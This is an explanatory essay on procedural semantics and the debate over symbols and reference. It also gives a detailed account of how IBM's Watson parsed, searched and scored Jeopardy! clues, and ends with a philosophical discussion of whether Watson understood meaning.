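Procedural semantics applies the operations view to ordinary language, holding that the meaning of an expression is the procedure it sets off in the system that processes it. *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* (Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat, 1995) reports that the computer scientist William Woods introduced the idea to computational linguistics in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and that it became the basis of several systems that let people question a database in English. Woods first worked with airline timetables, and a later system of his answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks.

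Suppose that someone types, "Does every flight from Boston to Chicago leave before noon?" A system of this type would turn the question into a procedure, which we can write in simplified form:

```
for each entry X in the flight table:
    if ORIGIN(X) is "Boston" and DESTINATION(X) is "Chicago":
        if DEPARTURE(X) is not earlier than 12:00:
            answer "No" and stop
answer "Yes"
```

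Each part of the sentence contributes something to the procedure. "Flight" determines which table the computer searches, and "from" and "to" determine which columns it checks. "Before noon" becomes a comparison of times. "Every" becomes the loop and the rule that a single exception makes the answer "No". If there are no flights from Boston to Chicago, the procedure answers "Yes", although the English leaves this case unclear. Logicians use "every" in this way, but a traveller might find the answer misleading.

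"Every" is a strong case for the operations view. Someone who always searched for exceptions in the right way, and answered accordingly, would seem to know what "every" means. "Boston" is a much weaker case, because the procedure only checks whether the word matches a string of letters in the table. If we replaced "Boston" with "Xqz" in the question, the program and the table, everything would run as before. So the procedure captures much of the meaning of words that organize a sentence, but hardly any of the meaning of a name.

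The theory was also vague about what these procedures themselves meant. Fernandes and his colleagues say that nobody had given a completely precise definition. The published accounts were semi-formal and relied heavily on the programming language Lisp, so the group supplied a full definition. Without one, the theory explains English by translating it into Lisp but doesn't explain what the Lisp means.

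Winograd used procedures more ambitiously in his program about the world of blocks. Winograd (1973) complains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that most researchers had modelled only one component of language, such as grammar or meaning. His own program combined them. It turned a phrase such as "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short program that searched the stored data for a cube, checked its colour, and looked for a pyramid on top of it. For "the cube", it could look back through the conversation to find which cube the speaker had in mind. This explains "the" more convincingly than most dictionaries do, although the cubes, as we saw earlier, did not exist.

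The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the theory to people. He compared understanding a sentence to compiling a program, which means translating it into a form the machine can run. A program can be compiled without being run, and similarly we can understand an order without obeying it or a question without answering it. In a related version of the theory, the meaning of "red" for a speaker is the procedure the speaker uses to apply the word in a given context.

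Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, treats "procedural semantics" as cognitive scientists' name for what philosophers call conceptual role semantics, the view that a symbol's meaning is its role in inference and in the rest of a system's processing. The flight example fits this view because the procedure gives each word a role. The theory therefore supports the claim about roles, but it supports the claim about reference only if a word's role can determine what the word refers to.

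For some subjects, such as chess, perhaps the meaning could lie in the operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that Turing wrote in the 1940s for a person to carry out by hand. The person doesn't need to know chess, and a string such as "N–QB7" may mean nothing to them. Yet a knight in chess is more or less whatever moves as a knight does, so if the operations handle "N" correctly, there may not be much more to its standing for a knight. But however a string is used in a timetable, it doesn't name Boston unless it has some connection with the city.

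### Are the procedures only about the machine?

Fodor turned this weakness into an objection to the whole approach in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). A computer can't run the flight procedure as written. It first has to compile it into machine language, in which a typical instruction might be to compare the contents of address 5012 with the contents of address 7040 and, if they match, jump to step 19. On the usual reading, such an instruction is about memory addresses and what they contain. So if the meaning of an English question is the procedure that the computer compiles it into, the question is about the inside of the computer, even though the person who typed it was asking about aeroplanes.

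Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters 11:40 for a flight that leaves at 12:40, and all the other flights leave in the morning. The English question asked whether all the flights leave before noon, and the true answer is "No". The procedure returns "Yes", which is the correct output because every departure time in the table is before noon. The question about flights and the question about table entries have different correct answers, so they can't have the same meaning.

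We could instead read the machine language so that the pattern at address 7040 refers to Boston. Fodor would allow this, but then our interpretation supplies the reference, and the procedure adds nothing. He regarded compiling as translation between two languages, which a machine can do without any information about what either language refers to. He also used the example, which Rapaport retells, of a war simulation and a chess program that run identically step by step.

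Fodor thought that letting the procedures include tests on the world, using cameras and microphones, would only revive verificationism, an old theory on which the meaning of a statement lies in how we would check it. Suppose a machine's test for "cow" uses a camera, and a good plastic model passes the test. We want to say the machine has made a mistake. But if "cow" means "whatever passes this test", the plastic model is a cow and the machine is right. A theory of meaning has to allow for a test giving the wrong result.

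### Replies to Fodor

Johnson-Laird replied later that year, accusing Fodor of attacking a straw man, and Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, thinks he defended the charge well. Machine language seems the wrong place to look for the meaning of a question about flights. The same procedure can run on computers with different instruction sets, and what they have in common isn't a fact about address 5012. At a higher level, we can describe the procedure in terms of flight entries and departure times, without mentioning addresses. This answers Fodor's point about machine language, but the clerk's mistake is just as much of a problem at the higher level, where the procedure is still about entries in a table.

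Newell and Simon's lecture, given three years before Fodor's article, contains a better reply. Their symbol system exists in a world that contains more than the system's own expressions. They say that an expression designates an object if a system that is given the expression can either affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The expression must give the system access to the object, but its shape is irrelevant, since any symbol may designate any expression.

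Memory addresses fit this definition very well. Given the number 5012, a computer can read or overwrite the byte at that address, so the number designates the byte whether or not anyone interprets it. The definition can also cover things outside the machine. If a command that contains the symbol B7 makes a robot's arm pick up a certain block, then B7 designates the block. This fact is about the block as well as the machine, so Fodor's objection doesn't apply to it.

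But a symbol can still refer to an object that the program can't access. Rapaport once watched a demonstration in which a robot picked up a block and then dropped it, because the block was not in quite the right position. The program went on executing "perfectly". If B7 designates the block only when the robot can affect it, then B7 seems to stop designating the block once somebody nudges it out of reach. Yet we want to say that the robot failed to move the block that the command was about. Human words can refer to things we can't affect, as when we talk about Napoleon.

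Rapaport uses examples like this to contrast two forms that a program might take. One is "Do P", where P is a series of steps, and the other is "In order to accomplish goal G, do P". The robot carried out the steps but did not achieve the goal. If programs have only the first form, their operational semantics can be correct even when the blocks end up all over the floor. If they have the second, the program is partly about the blocks, but in this case the goal came from the programmers.

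The other half of the definition, by contrast, is too broad. The timetable program's answer depends on when the flight really leaves, if the clerk types the time correctly. It also depends on the clerk, the keyboard and the electrical charge in the memory. By Newell and Simon's definition, the entry could designate any of these, so we need a further rule to pick out the flight. Their definition therefore partly supports the claim about reference, but only for machines whose operations are connected to things in the world, and it often leaves open which object a symbol designates. The definition resembles Melnyk's broader account of programs, in which running a program can require certain states to depend on red objects.

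Dennett thinks Fodor was asking for something that doesn't exist. Fodor agreed that a state's connections with inputs, outputs and other states make it a *belief*. But he thought they play only a minor part in determining the belief's content, for example that a flight leaves at noon. Dennett, who had argued since 1969 that content depends on function, thinks these connections determine both whether a state is a belief and what its content is.

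Fodor and Dennett disagree over the example of a frog that shoots out its tongue when a detector in its visual system responds to a passing fly. The detector's signal could be about flies or about small dark things. Fodor argued that the theory of evolution can't decide between these, since we can describe the mechanism's function either way. Dennett accepts this but asks why it should matter. He thinks considerations of resources and efficiency will rule out many silly answers, and he doesn't believe there is a further fact about what the signal is *really* about.

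If Dennett is right, the operations view is easier to defend, because it no longer has to provide a unique referent for every symbol when nothing else provides one either. It doesn't follow that the case for meaning is as strong for the timetable program as for the frog. The frog's detector has its function because frogs use it to catch the flies they live on, so that function already involves the world outside the frog. The program's string "Boston" has no comparable function unless we count the people who maintain the table and use the answers.

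The computer scientist Yorick Wilks was more willing to do without reference. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* responds to a later attack by Fodor and Ernest Lepore on theories of this kind. Fodor and Lepore defended the formula that the meaning of "dog" is DOG, where the capitals stand for what the word denotes. Wilks objects that this formula is uninformative. If the label is arbitrary, we could replace it with G00971, and then even an English speaker would learn nothing from the formula. It looks informative only because we read "DOG" as the ordinary English word. A useful dictionary defines a word with other words, such as "domestic canine animal", and Wilks concludes that meaning is best thought of as other words.

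Wilks also gives an example of what procedures can do with such a dictionary. A program can expand "X wants Y" into "X wants to do with Y whatever is normally done with Y". From "John wants a beer" and a stored entry about what beer is for, the program can infer that John wants to drink it. This is certainly part of what an English speaker understands by the sentence, and a rule that linked each word separately to its object would miss it. Here too, the improvement is in how the program handles the roles of words. Whether links between words could be enough for meaning is a larger question. Wilks admits that his account is circular but denies that the circle is vicious. He also keeps some connection between language and the world. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he suggests that we compare whole structures of representations with the world, rather than one word at a time.

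Wilks thought the approach could be defended philosophically, but he reports that many of his colleagues saw no need to do so. For them, it was enough that a system containing such rules worked acceptably well.

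## How did Watson get from a clue to an answer?

The IBM researchers who built Watson kept a new algorithm only if it improved Watson's results on large sets of test clues. Their papers describe in detail what the finished program did.

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and the first of three contestants to press a button gets to respond. The response must be phrased as a question, such as "Who is Ulysses S. Grant?" A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's total and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants have to judge how likely they are to be right before they press the button.

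*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the design, called DeepQA. ("QA" stands for question answering. Despite the name, the system did not use deep neural networks.) The program generated many possible answers to a clue, rather than settling on one reading and looking up the answer. It then collected evidence about each possible answer and ran dozens of separate algorithms to score that evidence. In a later account, David Ferrucci, who led the project, says the team assumed from the start that no single algorithm would be enough.

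### Analysing the clue

Watson received each clue and its category as text. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sounds.

*Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System* (Lally and Fodor, 2011) uses a clue from the category "Poets & Poetry" about a man who worked in a Yukon bank before publishing *Songs of a Sourdough* in 1907. First, a parser turned the sentence into a tree showing how its words depended on one another. For the words "he published" and the title that followed, it recorded "published" as a form of the verb "publish", "he" as the subject and the title as the object. It gave each item a number that later rules used to refer to it.

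Watson next used rules to find the focus, which is the part of the clue that the answer would replace to make a complete statement. Here it was "he". It used other rules to find the "lexical answer type", a word that shows what kind of thing the answer is, and took "poet" from the category. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and his colleagues found that about 12 percent had no explicit type word. The rest used about 2,500 different type words, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so a special database for each common type would have left most of the clues uncovered.

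The program then looked for relations between the things mentioned in the clue. Under one rule, simplified here, it looked for a verb on a list that included "write" and "publish", checked that the verb's subject could be an author and its object a composition, and recorded the subject as the author of the object. For the poet clue, this rule produced the fact authorOf(1,3), where 1 stood for "he" and 3 for the book. The engineers wrote such rules in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer searches for ways to satisfy them.

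One clue could contain several relations. In *Relation extraction and scoring in DeepQA*, Wang, Kalyanpur and colleagues give the example of a clue about a star of the television series *Picket Fences* who made his debut alongside Robert Redford in the 1962 film *War Hunt*, in which both played soldiers. The rules found three relations between an actor and a production and two between an actor and a character. They also attached the date to the film.

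Some clues needed to be split into smaller questions. One asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. The program could run its whole procedure once to find the four countries, Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and again to find which of them was farthest north. It could try a clue both split and unsplit and compare the scores of the resulting answers, so it did not have to determine beforehand whether splitting was right.

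### Searching for candidates

Watson had no internet connection during the game, so the engineers had to choose its texts in advance. In *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the answers to a random set of 3,500 clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. Their basic collection was a copy of Wikipedia from August 2010, with 3.5 million articles and 13 gigabytes of text.

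The program searched this collection in three ways. First, it looked for whole articles that matched the clue and took their titles as candidates. An article called "Robert W. Service" should match the poet clue well, because it is likely to mention the bank, the Yukon and the book. Second, it looked inside articles about things the clue named, such as *Songs of a Sourdough*. Third, it ran an ordinary search for short passages anywhere in the collection. The passage search alone included the right answer among its candidates for 64.7 percent of clues. The three searches together did so for 77.1 percent, with an average of 178 candidates per clue. After later scoring, the right answer ranked first for 59.0 percent of clues.

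To do better, the engineers added dictionaries, collections of quotations, several editions of the Bible, other encyclopedias, news articles and popular books. They kept a new source if it added more right answers than it displaced. They also rearranged some texts to suit the first kind of search. For example, they put each Shakespeare character's lines into a document titled with the character's name, so that a search for a quotation could find the speaker.

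The program could also query databases, but it could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2 percent of clues. Other clues depended on something they didn't mention. In one, a man hears that George Mallory's body has been found and says he still thinks he was first. To reach the answer, Edmund Hillary, the program first had to identify Mount Everest as the missing link.

Ferrucci and his colleagues eventually aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. If the right answer wasn't on the list, no later stage could recover it. A wrong candidate did much less harm, since the scoring could still reject it.

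### Scoring the evidence

A quick first round of scoring reduced the list to roughly 100 candidates. The program searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the words of the clue to find passages that mentioned both. More than 50 scoring components then assessed the candidates and the evidence.

Ferrucci and his colleagues show how three of Watson's scoring algorithms handled the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". One passage the search returned was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Both names in it were possible answers.

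| Scorer | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The words that the clue and the passage shared, with rarer words counting for more | "Nixon" and "Ford" nearly equal |
| Sequence matching | The longest similar stretches of text, such as the date | "Nixon" and "Ford" nearly equal |
| Logical form | The relations between the words, such as who pardoned whom | "Nixon" higher |

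The first two scorers couldn't separate the candidates because the passage had the same words in the same order whichever man was the answer. The third depended on the parse. In the clue, "he" is the grammatical subject of "was pardoned", although he received the pardon. McCord, Murdock and Boguraev, in *Deep parsing in Watson*, call their parsing "deep" because it produces a level of logical structure as well as the surface grammar. At that level, "Nixon" in the passage matched "he" in the clue because both were the object of the pardoning, and "Ford" was not.

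Relations also helped with the poet clue. One passage gave the book's title followed by "by Robert W. Service". It contained no verb, so the rule about writing and publishing didn't apply. But the engineers had written other rules for authorOf, including one for a composition followed by "by" and an author. The clue and the passage therefore shared the authorOf relation, with "Robert W. Service" in the passage where the clue had "he", and this counted as good evidence for Service.

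Other scorers checked dates, places and types. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were "Thoreau" and "Cervantes", and comparing dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border, simple search scores were higher for Bolivia because the news had often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Argentina, the right answer, scored better on location, supporting passages and source reliability.

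Types could be harder to check than dates. Slides by Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, discuss a clue about cell division whose answer had to be a "liquid" surrounding the nucleus. The correct answer was cytoplasm, which scored only 0.2 for being a liquid, while plasma scored 0.7. A passage described cytoplasm as a "fluid", so the program had to check whether a fluid counts as a liquid. Patterns it had extracted from large amounts of text supported this, and cytoplasm's score went up.

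### From scores to a confidence

The program next combined candidates that were different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and merged their scores. It then turned each candidate's scores into a single estimate of how likely that candidate was to be right. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, did this with machine learning in several phases. They ran the system on training clues with known answers, and a learning procedure used the results to work out how much weight to give each score.

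A much simpler model of this general type shows the principle. It multiplies each score *s* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *b*))

Suppose that "Nixon" and "Ford" both score 0.8 for word matching and 0.8 for sequence matching, but "Nixon" scores 0.9 for logical form and "Ford" only 0.2. If training has given the three scores weights of 1, 1 and 3, and the constant is −3, the totals are 1.3 for "Nixon" and −0.8 for "Ford", which give confidences of about 79 percent and 31 percent. (They add up to more than 100 percent because this model assesses each candidate separately.) These numbers are invented, and Watson combined far more scores. It also used different learned models for different kinds of clue, since a score that helps with a factual clue may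 be useless for a rhyming puzzle.

According to slides from IBM (2011), Watson ranked its possible answers and buzzed in if its confidence in the best one was above a threshold. The decision to buzz in also depended on the state of the game, and separate statistical models chose the next square on the board and the size of each bet. A lecture from Texas A&M University (2015) reproduces an IBM diagram in which the question-answering system receives a clue and a category and sends answers and confidences to a game controller, which is connected to the strategy and speech modules. If "Robert W. Service" ranked first with enough confidence, and Watson buzzed in before its opponents, a synthetic voice would respond, "Who is Robert W. Service?"

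Good confidence estimates mattered as much as good answers. Suppose two systems each produce the right answer to 40 out of 100 clues. If one system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can attempt the 50 clues with the highest scores and get 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. If the other's scores are no better than chance, it will get about 40 percent right however few clues it attempts. Raising the confidence threshold makes a system attempt fewer clues, but improves its precision only if its scores are informative.

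### Hand-written rules and learned weights

People wrote much of Watson's knowledge of language directly, including the parser's grammar and the rules for finding the focus and the answer type. For relations, the engineers wrote between 10 and 20 rules for each of about 30 types. They concentrated on films, books and music, which come up often in the show, and on general matters such as dates and birthplaces. They also used databases and taxonomies that others had built, including WordNet, which groups English words by meaning. People also designed the individual scorers, even where the scorers' settings came from training.

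Writing rules for every relation would have taken too long, so Wang and his colleagues also trained detectors for more than 7,000 relations. They took their examples from Wikipedia, where many articles have a box of basic facts. The box for Albert Einstein lists the University of Zurich as a place where he studied. The training program looked for the first sentence in the article that mentioned both Einstein and the university, and treated it as an example of this relation. The researchers collected 620,000 examples this way, about 20 percent of them wrong. If someone was born and died in the same town, for instance, the program could take a sentence about the death as an example of how to state a birthplace.

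On nine relations that both methods covered, 83 percent of the hand-written rules' detections were correct, compared with 58 percent of the learned detectors'. Each method found about 41 percent of the actual instances. The learned detectors' advantage was that they covered many more relations.

Neither method added much to the final score. The detectors found a relation in only 13.6 percent of clues, and the system answered 82 percent of those correctly without the detectors. Using relations to look up candidates in a database produced no statistically significant gain. Using them to score passages produced a significant gain, but it was only about 0.6 percent in the complete system. Many components overlapped, so removing any one of them might change little, and Ferrucci and his colleagues say that no single algorithm dominated. It would therefore be misleading to treat the authorOf rule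 or the logical analysis of "pardoned" as the main source of Watson's accuracy.

### What the engineers meant by "semantic"

The IBM papers often use the word "semantic", but seldom in the philosophers' sense. A "semantic relation" is a labelled link such as authorOf, as opposed to a grammatical link such as subject or object. Many wordings can express the same relation, including "a Mary Shelley tale" and "Twain's travel books", and the label lets the program treat them alike. In the previous section's terms, the label therefore has a role in the program's processing. One point in dispute is whether this also makes the label refer to authorship.

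The program expressed "semantic similarity" as a number. Wang and his colleagues give the example of the clue "This hockey defenseman ended his career on June 5, 2008" and a passage saying that Wesley announced his retirement on that date after his twentieth season in the NHL. Apart from the date, the two share very few words, so a word-matching scorer gives them a low score, but both describe the end of a sporting career. To detect this similarity, the program represented the relation in the clue and the relation in the passage as lists of numbers, which showed how strongly each relation was associated with various groups of relations. It then calculated how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction.

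A high score of this kind supports an answer but doesn't prove it correct. In another of their examples, the clue describes Mexico's northernmost state and adds that part of its name means "low". The passage is about Quintana Roo, a Mexican state that contains the northernmost point of the Yucatán Peninsula. The scorer can match "Mexico's" with "Mexican" and find "northernmost" in both texts, but the right answer is Baja California.

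"Deep" and "shallow" refer to how much structure a method uses. Shallow methods compare words, their order and how often they occur together. They work on almost any text but easily produce errors, as with Ford and Nixon. Deep methods use logical structure, defined relations and taxonomies, and can support definite inferences, such as that Sydney can't be the answer to a question about an Asian city. But they fail if the parser makes a mistake or the database has a gap. Ferrucci and his colleagues aimed to balance "strict semantics and shallow semantics" in one system. The distinction between deep and shallow is different from the one between syntax and semantics, because a deep parser also applies rules to the forms of words.

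The engineers sometimes explicitly set meaning aside. They defined the lexical answer type as a word in the clue that specifies the type of answer, "without any attempt to understand its semantics". Each scorer that checked types could then use its own method to match the word to its own categories. The engineers also used "semantics" to refer to what a score represented, such as a probability or a count.

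*Explaining Watson Polymath Style* (2015) argues that Watson almost completely abandoned the standard view of semantics, at least for answering questions. It used nearly all the techniques of computational linguistics, including parsing, logical forms and working out what pronouns refer to. But it used them to score certain aspects of syntax and semantics, and only in the context of a particular question and the evidence for a candidate answer, without having to produce a complete statement of what the clue meant at any stage.

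### Speed, accuracy and the match

An early version of Watson took about two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. Epstein, Schor and colleagues explain in *Making Watson fast* that the program had to find an answer and estimate its confidence in it in the few seconds that the host took to read the clue. The design made this possible because most of the work consisted of small independent tasks, such as scoring one passage, which many processors could do at the same time. For the match, IBM used 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and about 15 terabytes of memory. Two hours of work divided evenly among those cores would take 2.5 seconds, and Watson usually answered in two to six seconds.

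IBM's researchers measured a system's accuracy by both the share of clues it attempted and its precision on those clues. They started with PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four people at IBM had developed over six years, and spent four weeks adapting it to the quiz. For comparison, they analysed nearly 2,000 past games, including the 74 that Ken Jennings won in a row in 2004.

| Player | Share of clues attempted | Precision |
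|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Jennings in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The table makes Watson look slightly better against people than it was. The human figures come from real games, in which a contestant could respond only after beating two others to the button, while Watson could attempt any clue in the tests. Watson had won 64 percent of its practice games against former contestants by the time of the 2010 paper.

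Watson improved in many small steps. The team, which grew from about a dozen scientists to 25 people, ran more than 8,000 documented experiments in four years. Progress slowed as the remaining problems became harder or more specialized. When one researcher put the test clues in chronological order, the team discovered that Watson did worse on clues from after 2002, when the show had started making them more playful.

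The methods were useful for more than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2010 the team tried the system on questions from a government-run evaluation, which were much simpler in form. It answered 51 percent correctly without adaptation and 67 percent after the team added some components and retrained the ranking.

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful contestants, in January 2011, and the match aired from 14 to 16 February. Over two games, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. Part of Watson's advantage was that it could press its button quickly. It received an electronic signal and could respond within about eight thousandths of a second, while the human players had to react to a light or guess when it would come on. Bets and luck also affect the totals, and Ferrucci and his colleagues had warned that a few games would not be a statistically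 meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions. Their tests on thousands of clues are better evidence of that.

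## Did Watson's success show that it grasped meaning?

Watson could answer ordinary English clues on almost any subject well enough to beat the best human players, so it seemed to be strong evidence for the operations view. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Answering *Jeopardy!* clues reliably requires extracting their meaning.
2. Watson answered them reliably, and did so only by performing operations on symbols.
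3. Therefore, operations on symbols can extract meaning.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true in the same sense of "extracting meaning". Everyday experience supports the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists *Jeopardy!* with chess and essay writing among the activities that, in our experience, require understanding, and then asks whether a computer's skill at them shows that it understands.

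The fullest statement of the argument is in the message-board thread *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, where two participants, wolfpup and HalfManHalfWit, argued about Watson over many posts. The exchange probably took place in 2019, since HalfManHalfWit mentions "recent" text samples from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced that February. According to wolfpup, Watson appears to really understand a clue, "clearly extracting high-level semantics from it the way a person would." HalfManHalfWit leaves open whether Watson extracts meaning, and claims only that skill at *Jeopardy!* doesn't prove it.

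### A table with the same answers

HalfManHalfWit's imagined "lookup-table Watson" stores every clue anyone could set, each paired with the response Watson would give. If the clue is about a mythical horned horse that only a virgin can capture, the machine compares it with the stored clues one by one until it finds a match, then prints "What is a unicorn?" It uses no information about unicorns or horses. If this machine would play as well as Watson while understanding nothing, then playing that well doesn't require understanding, and the first premise is false.

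Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the idea in 1956, long before Watson. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a detailed version of it against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It could continue like this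 for the whole hour, whatever the judge typed. Yet Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

Block compares this to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once we know his method, we can learn nothing about his own ability from his good moves.

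Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and he doesn't discuss meaning separately. HalfManHalfWit distinguishes intelligence from understanding, accepting that whatever acts intelligently is intelligent, including the table, but denying that the table understands anything. wolfpup considers this a contradiction. The position is consistent if intelligence depends only on what a system can do and understanding depends on something more, but wolfpup rejects that distinction.

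In *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, wolfpup also replies that we deny understanding to lookup tables only because the ones we know are small. wolfpup argues that an unlimited table could do anything a computation could, so it should be able to derive meaning too. HalfManHalfWit answers that the entries in a table never interact, so adding one can't change what the machine does with the earlier ones. Suppose one machine has a tiny table that covers only a single short chat about a football match, and a second has an enormous table that includes the same chat. If somebody happens to have exactly that chat with each machine, both give the same replies in the same way. If only the second understands, the difference must come from entries it never uses during the chat.

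HalfManHalfWit then adds a bomb that will destroy the second machine if it consults any other entry. Either the machine still understands, although it can never use the other entries, or a bomb that never goes off has taken its understanding away. HalfManHalfWit finds both answers absurd. But this last step proves too much, because a person who would be blown up for departing from a script could still understand the conversation. A person's replies draw on what they know about football even when the conversation doesn't mention it, whereas the table's reply comes only from the matching line. So the example depends on how each machine produces its replies.

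### Could anyone build it?

Another participant in the thread objects that there aren't enough atoms in the universe to build Watson as a lookup table. That is true of a table for conversation, by Schwitzgebel's estimate for five minutes of Chinese.

A quiz needs a much smaller table, because each clue largely stands alone, whereas a reply in conversation may depend on everything said before. Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Proper names, dates and category titles would add to the number of possible clues, but they would have to multiply Miller's figure by about 10⁵⁰ to reach the number of atoms in the universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. Still, nobody could compile the table in practice, because at three seconds a clue,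 Watson would need about 95 million years to fill in 10¹⁵ entries.

Block doesn't think the table's size matters, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. HalfManHalfWit makes the same argument about Watson. If the first premise says that answering clues *by definition* involves extracting their meaning, the table refutes it, however large the table would have to be.

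The premise could instead be a claim about machines that people can build. Two games of *Jeopardy!* contain at most 122 clues, so a table with 122 lines could have reproduced every response Watson gave on television. Nobody thinks Watson worked like this, because its engineers didn't know the clues in advance and it had done well on thousands of other clues it hadn't seen before. Its results are therefore good evidence that it had a general method for answering new clues.

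Watson's correct answers don't show that its method involved grasping meaning. Even if we rule out a lookup table, there may be many other ways to answer clues without understanding them, and Watson's may be one. An argument that assumes every practical method must involve understanding assumes what it was supposed to prove.

### From the answers to the operations

The more natural reply is that Watson wasn't a lookup table. It parsed each clue, looked for relations between the things mentioned, searched for candidates and weighed the evidence for each. wolfpup makes this reply repeatedly, quoting IBM's description of the component that analysed the clues. But wolfpup also insists that we can judge intelligence only by behaviour, and that the mechanism doesn't matter. These positions conflict, because if only behaviour matters, Watson's parser is irrelevant and we have to say that the table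 understands too.

Block anticipated the objection that a definition of intelligence could exclude his machine by requiring sensible replies that don't depend on an explosive search through possibilities. He answers that this condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point, which he calls "psychologism". This is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

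Not everyone accepts psychologism. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. But even if a demanding enough test of behaviour could reveal understanding, *Jeopardy!* is not very demanding in this respect. Watson never had to explain a response, correct a misunderstanding or discuss the previous clue.

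McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block in another way. If we had a computer model of a mind, another program could work out everything the model would say in every possible conversation and store the results in a table. McDermott regards this table as an optimized version of the model, and argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the model. We could also say that the thinking took place when the model worked out its replies, and that the table only records the results. This disagreement matters less in Watson's case than it may seem, because a table of Watson's responses would come from Watson's operations. On either view, we would still have to ask whether those operations involved any grasp of meaning.

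Block's programmers think of every reply their machine gives, but no IBM engineer had thought of Watson's response to a new clue. Block says that if we build a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows could be its own rather than its designers'. Watson had something like this, since it learned from training clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence, although it took its facts from texts that people had written. It therefore didn't merely show its makers' intelligence, in Block's sense, but this doesn't establish that it understood anything.

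Critics sometimes call such methods tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist, did rely on tricks. It looked for words such as "father" in what the user typed and returned a stock reply, such as asking what else came to mind when they thought of their father. HalfManHalfWit cites it as proof that a program can seem to understand without understanding. But the program soon failed when tested seriously, and McDermott warns against assuming that a longer list of such tricks would do much better. "One man's tricks are another man's trade," he writes. If we call Watson's scoring methods tricks, we still have to explain how they fall short of understanding.

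### What the "semantic analysis" produced

To support the claim that Watson extracted meaning, *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death* includes wolfpup's quotation of an IBM example about a man who won two Oscars for acting, for playing a tough cop in 1971 and a brutal sheriff in 1992. Watson's semantic analysis turned this into a set of relations:

```
awardType(Oscar)
awardWinner(focus)
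awardRole(tough_cop)
awardCategory(acting)
```

Here "focus" marks the person the clue asks for, Gene Hackman. The program could use these relations to fill the slots in a stored structure about awards, which helped it find the answer.

HalfManHalfWit suspects that IBM was using "semantics" in the computer scientist's sense, for the procedures that an input sets off. wolfpup replies that the quoted passages are instead about analysing the question. wolfpup is right that this analysis isn't just operational semantics, because awardRole(tough_cop), like authorOf, is a piece of data with a role in the program's processing, not an instruction.

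This doesn't show that "Oscar" referred to an award, any more than the flight program's use of "Boston" showed that the string referred to the city. The list of relations seems to state what the clue means because we read the labels as English. HalfManHalfWit makes the related point that a program can break down a question by its structure, that is, by which kinds of words stand where.

wolfpup also argues from the purpose of the project. IBM built Watson to answer questions in natural language, and Ferrucci headed a department of "Semantic Analysis and Integration", so wolfpup thinks it absurd to say that Watson didn't do what its engineers had designed it to do. HalfManHalfWit compares this to defending homeopathy by pointing out that its practitioners intend to heal people and that many patients get better. The comparison is unfair in one way. Homeopathic patients get better for other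 reasons, but Watson's analysis really did help to produce its answers. The engineers are authorities on what their program did. But whether that amounts to grasping meaning is a philosophical question, and their job titles can't answer it.

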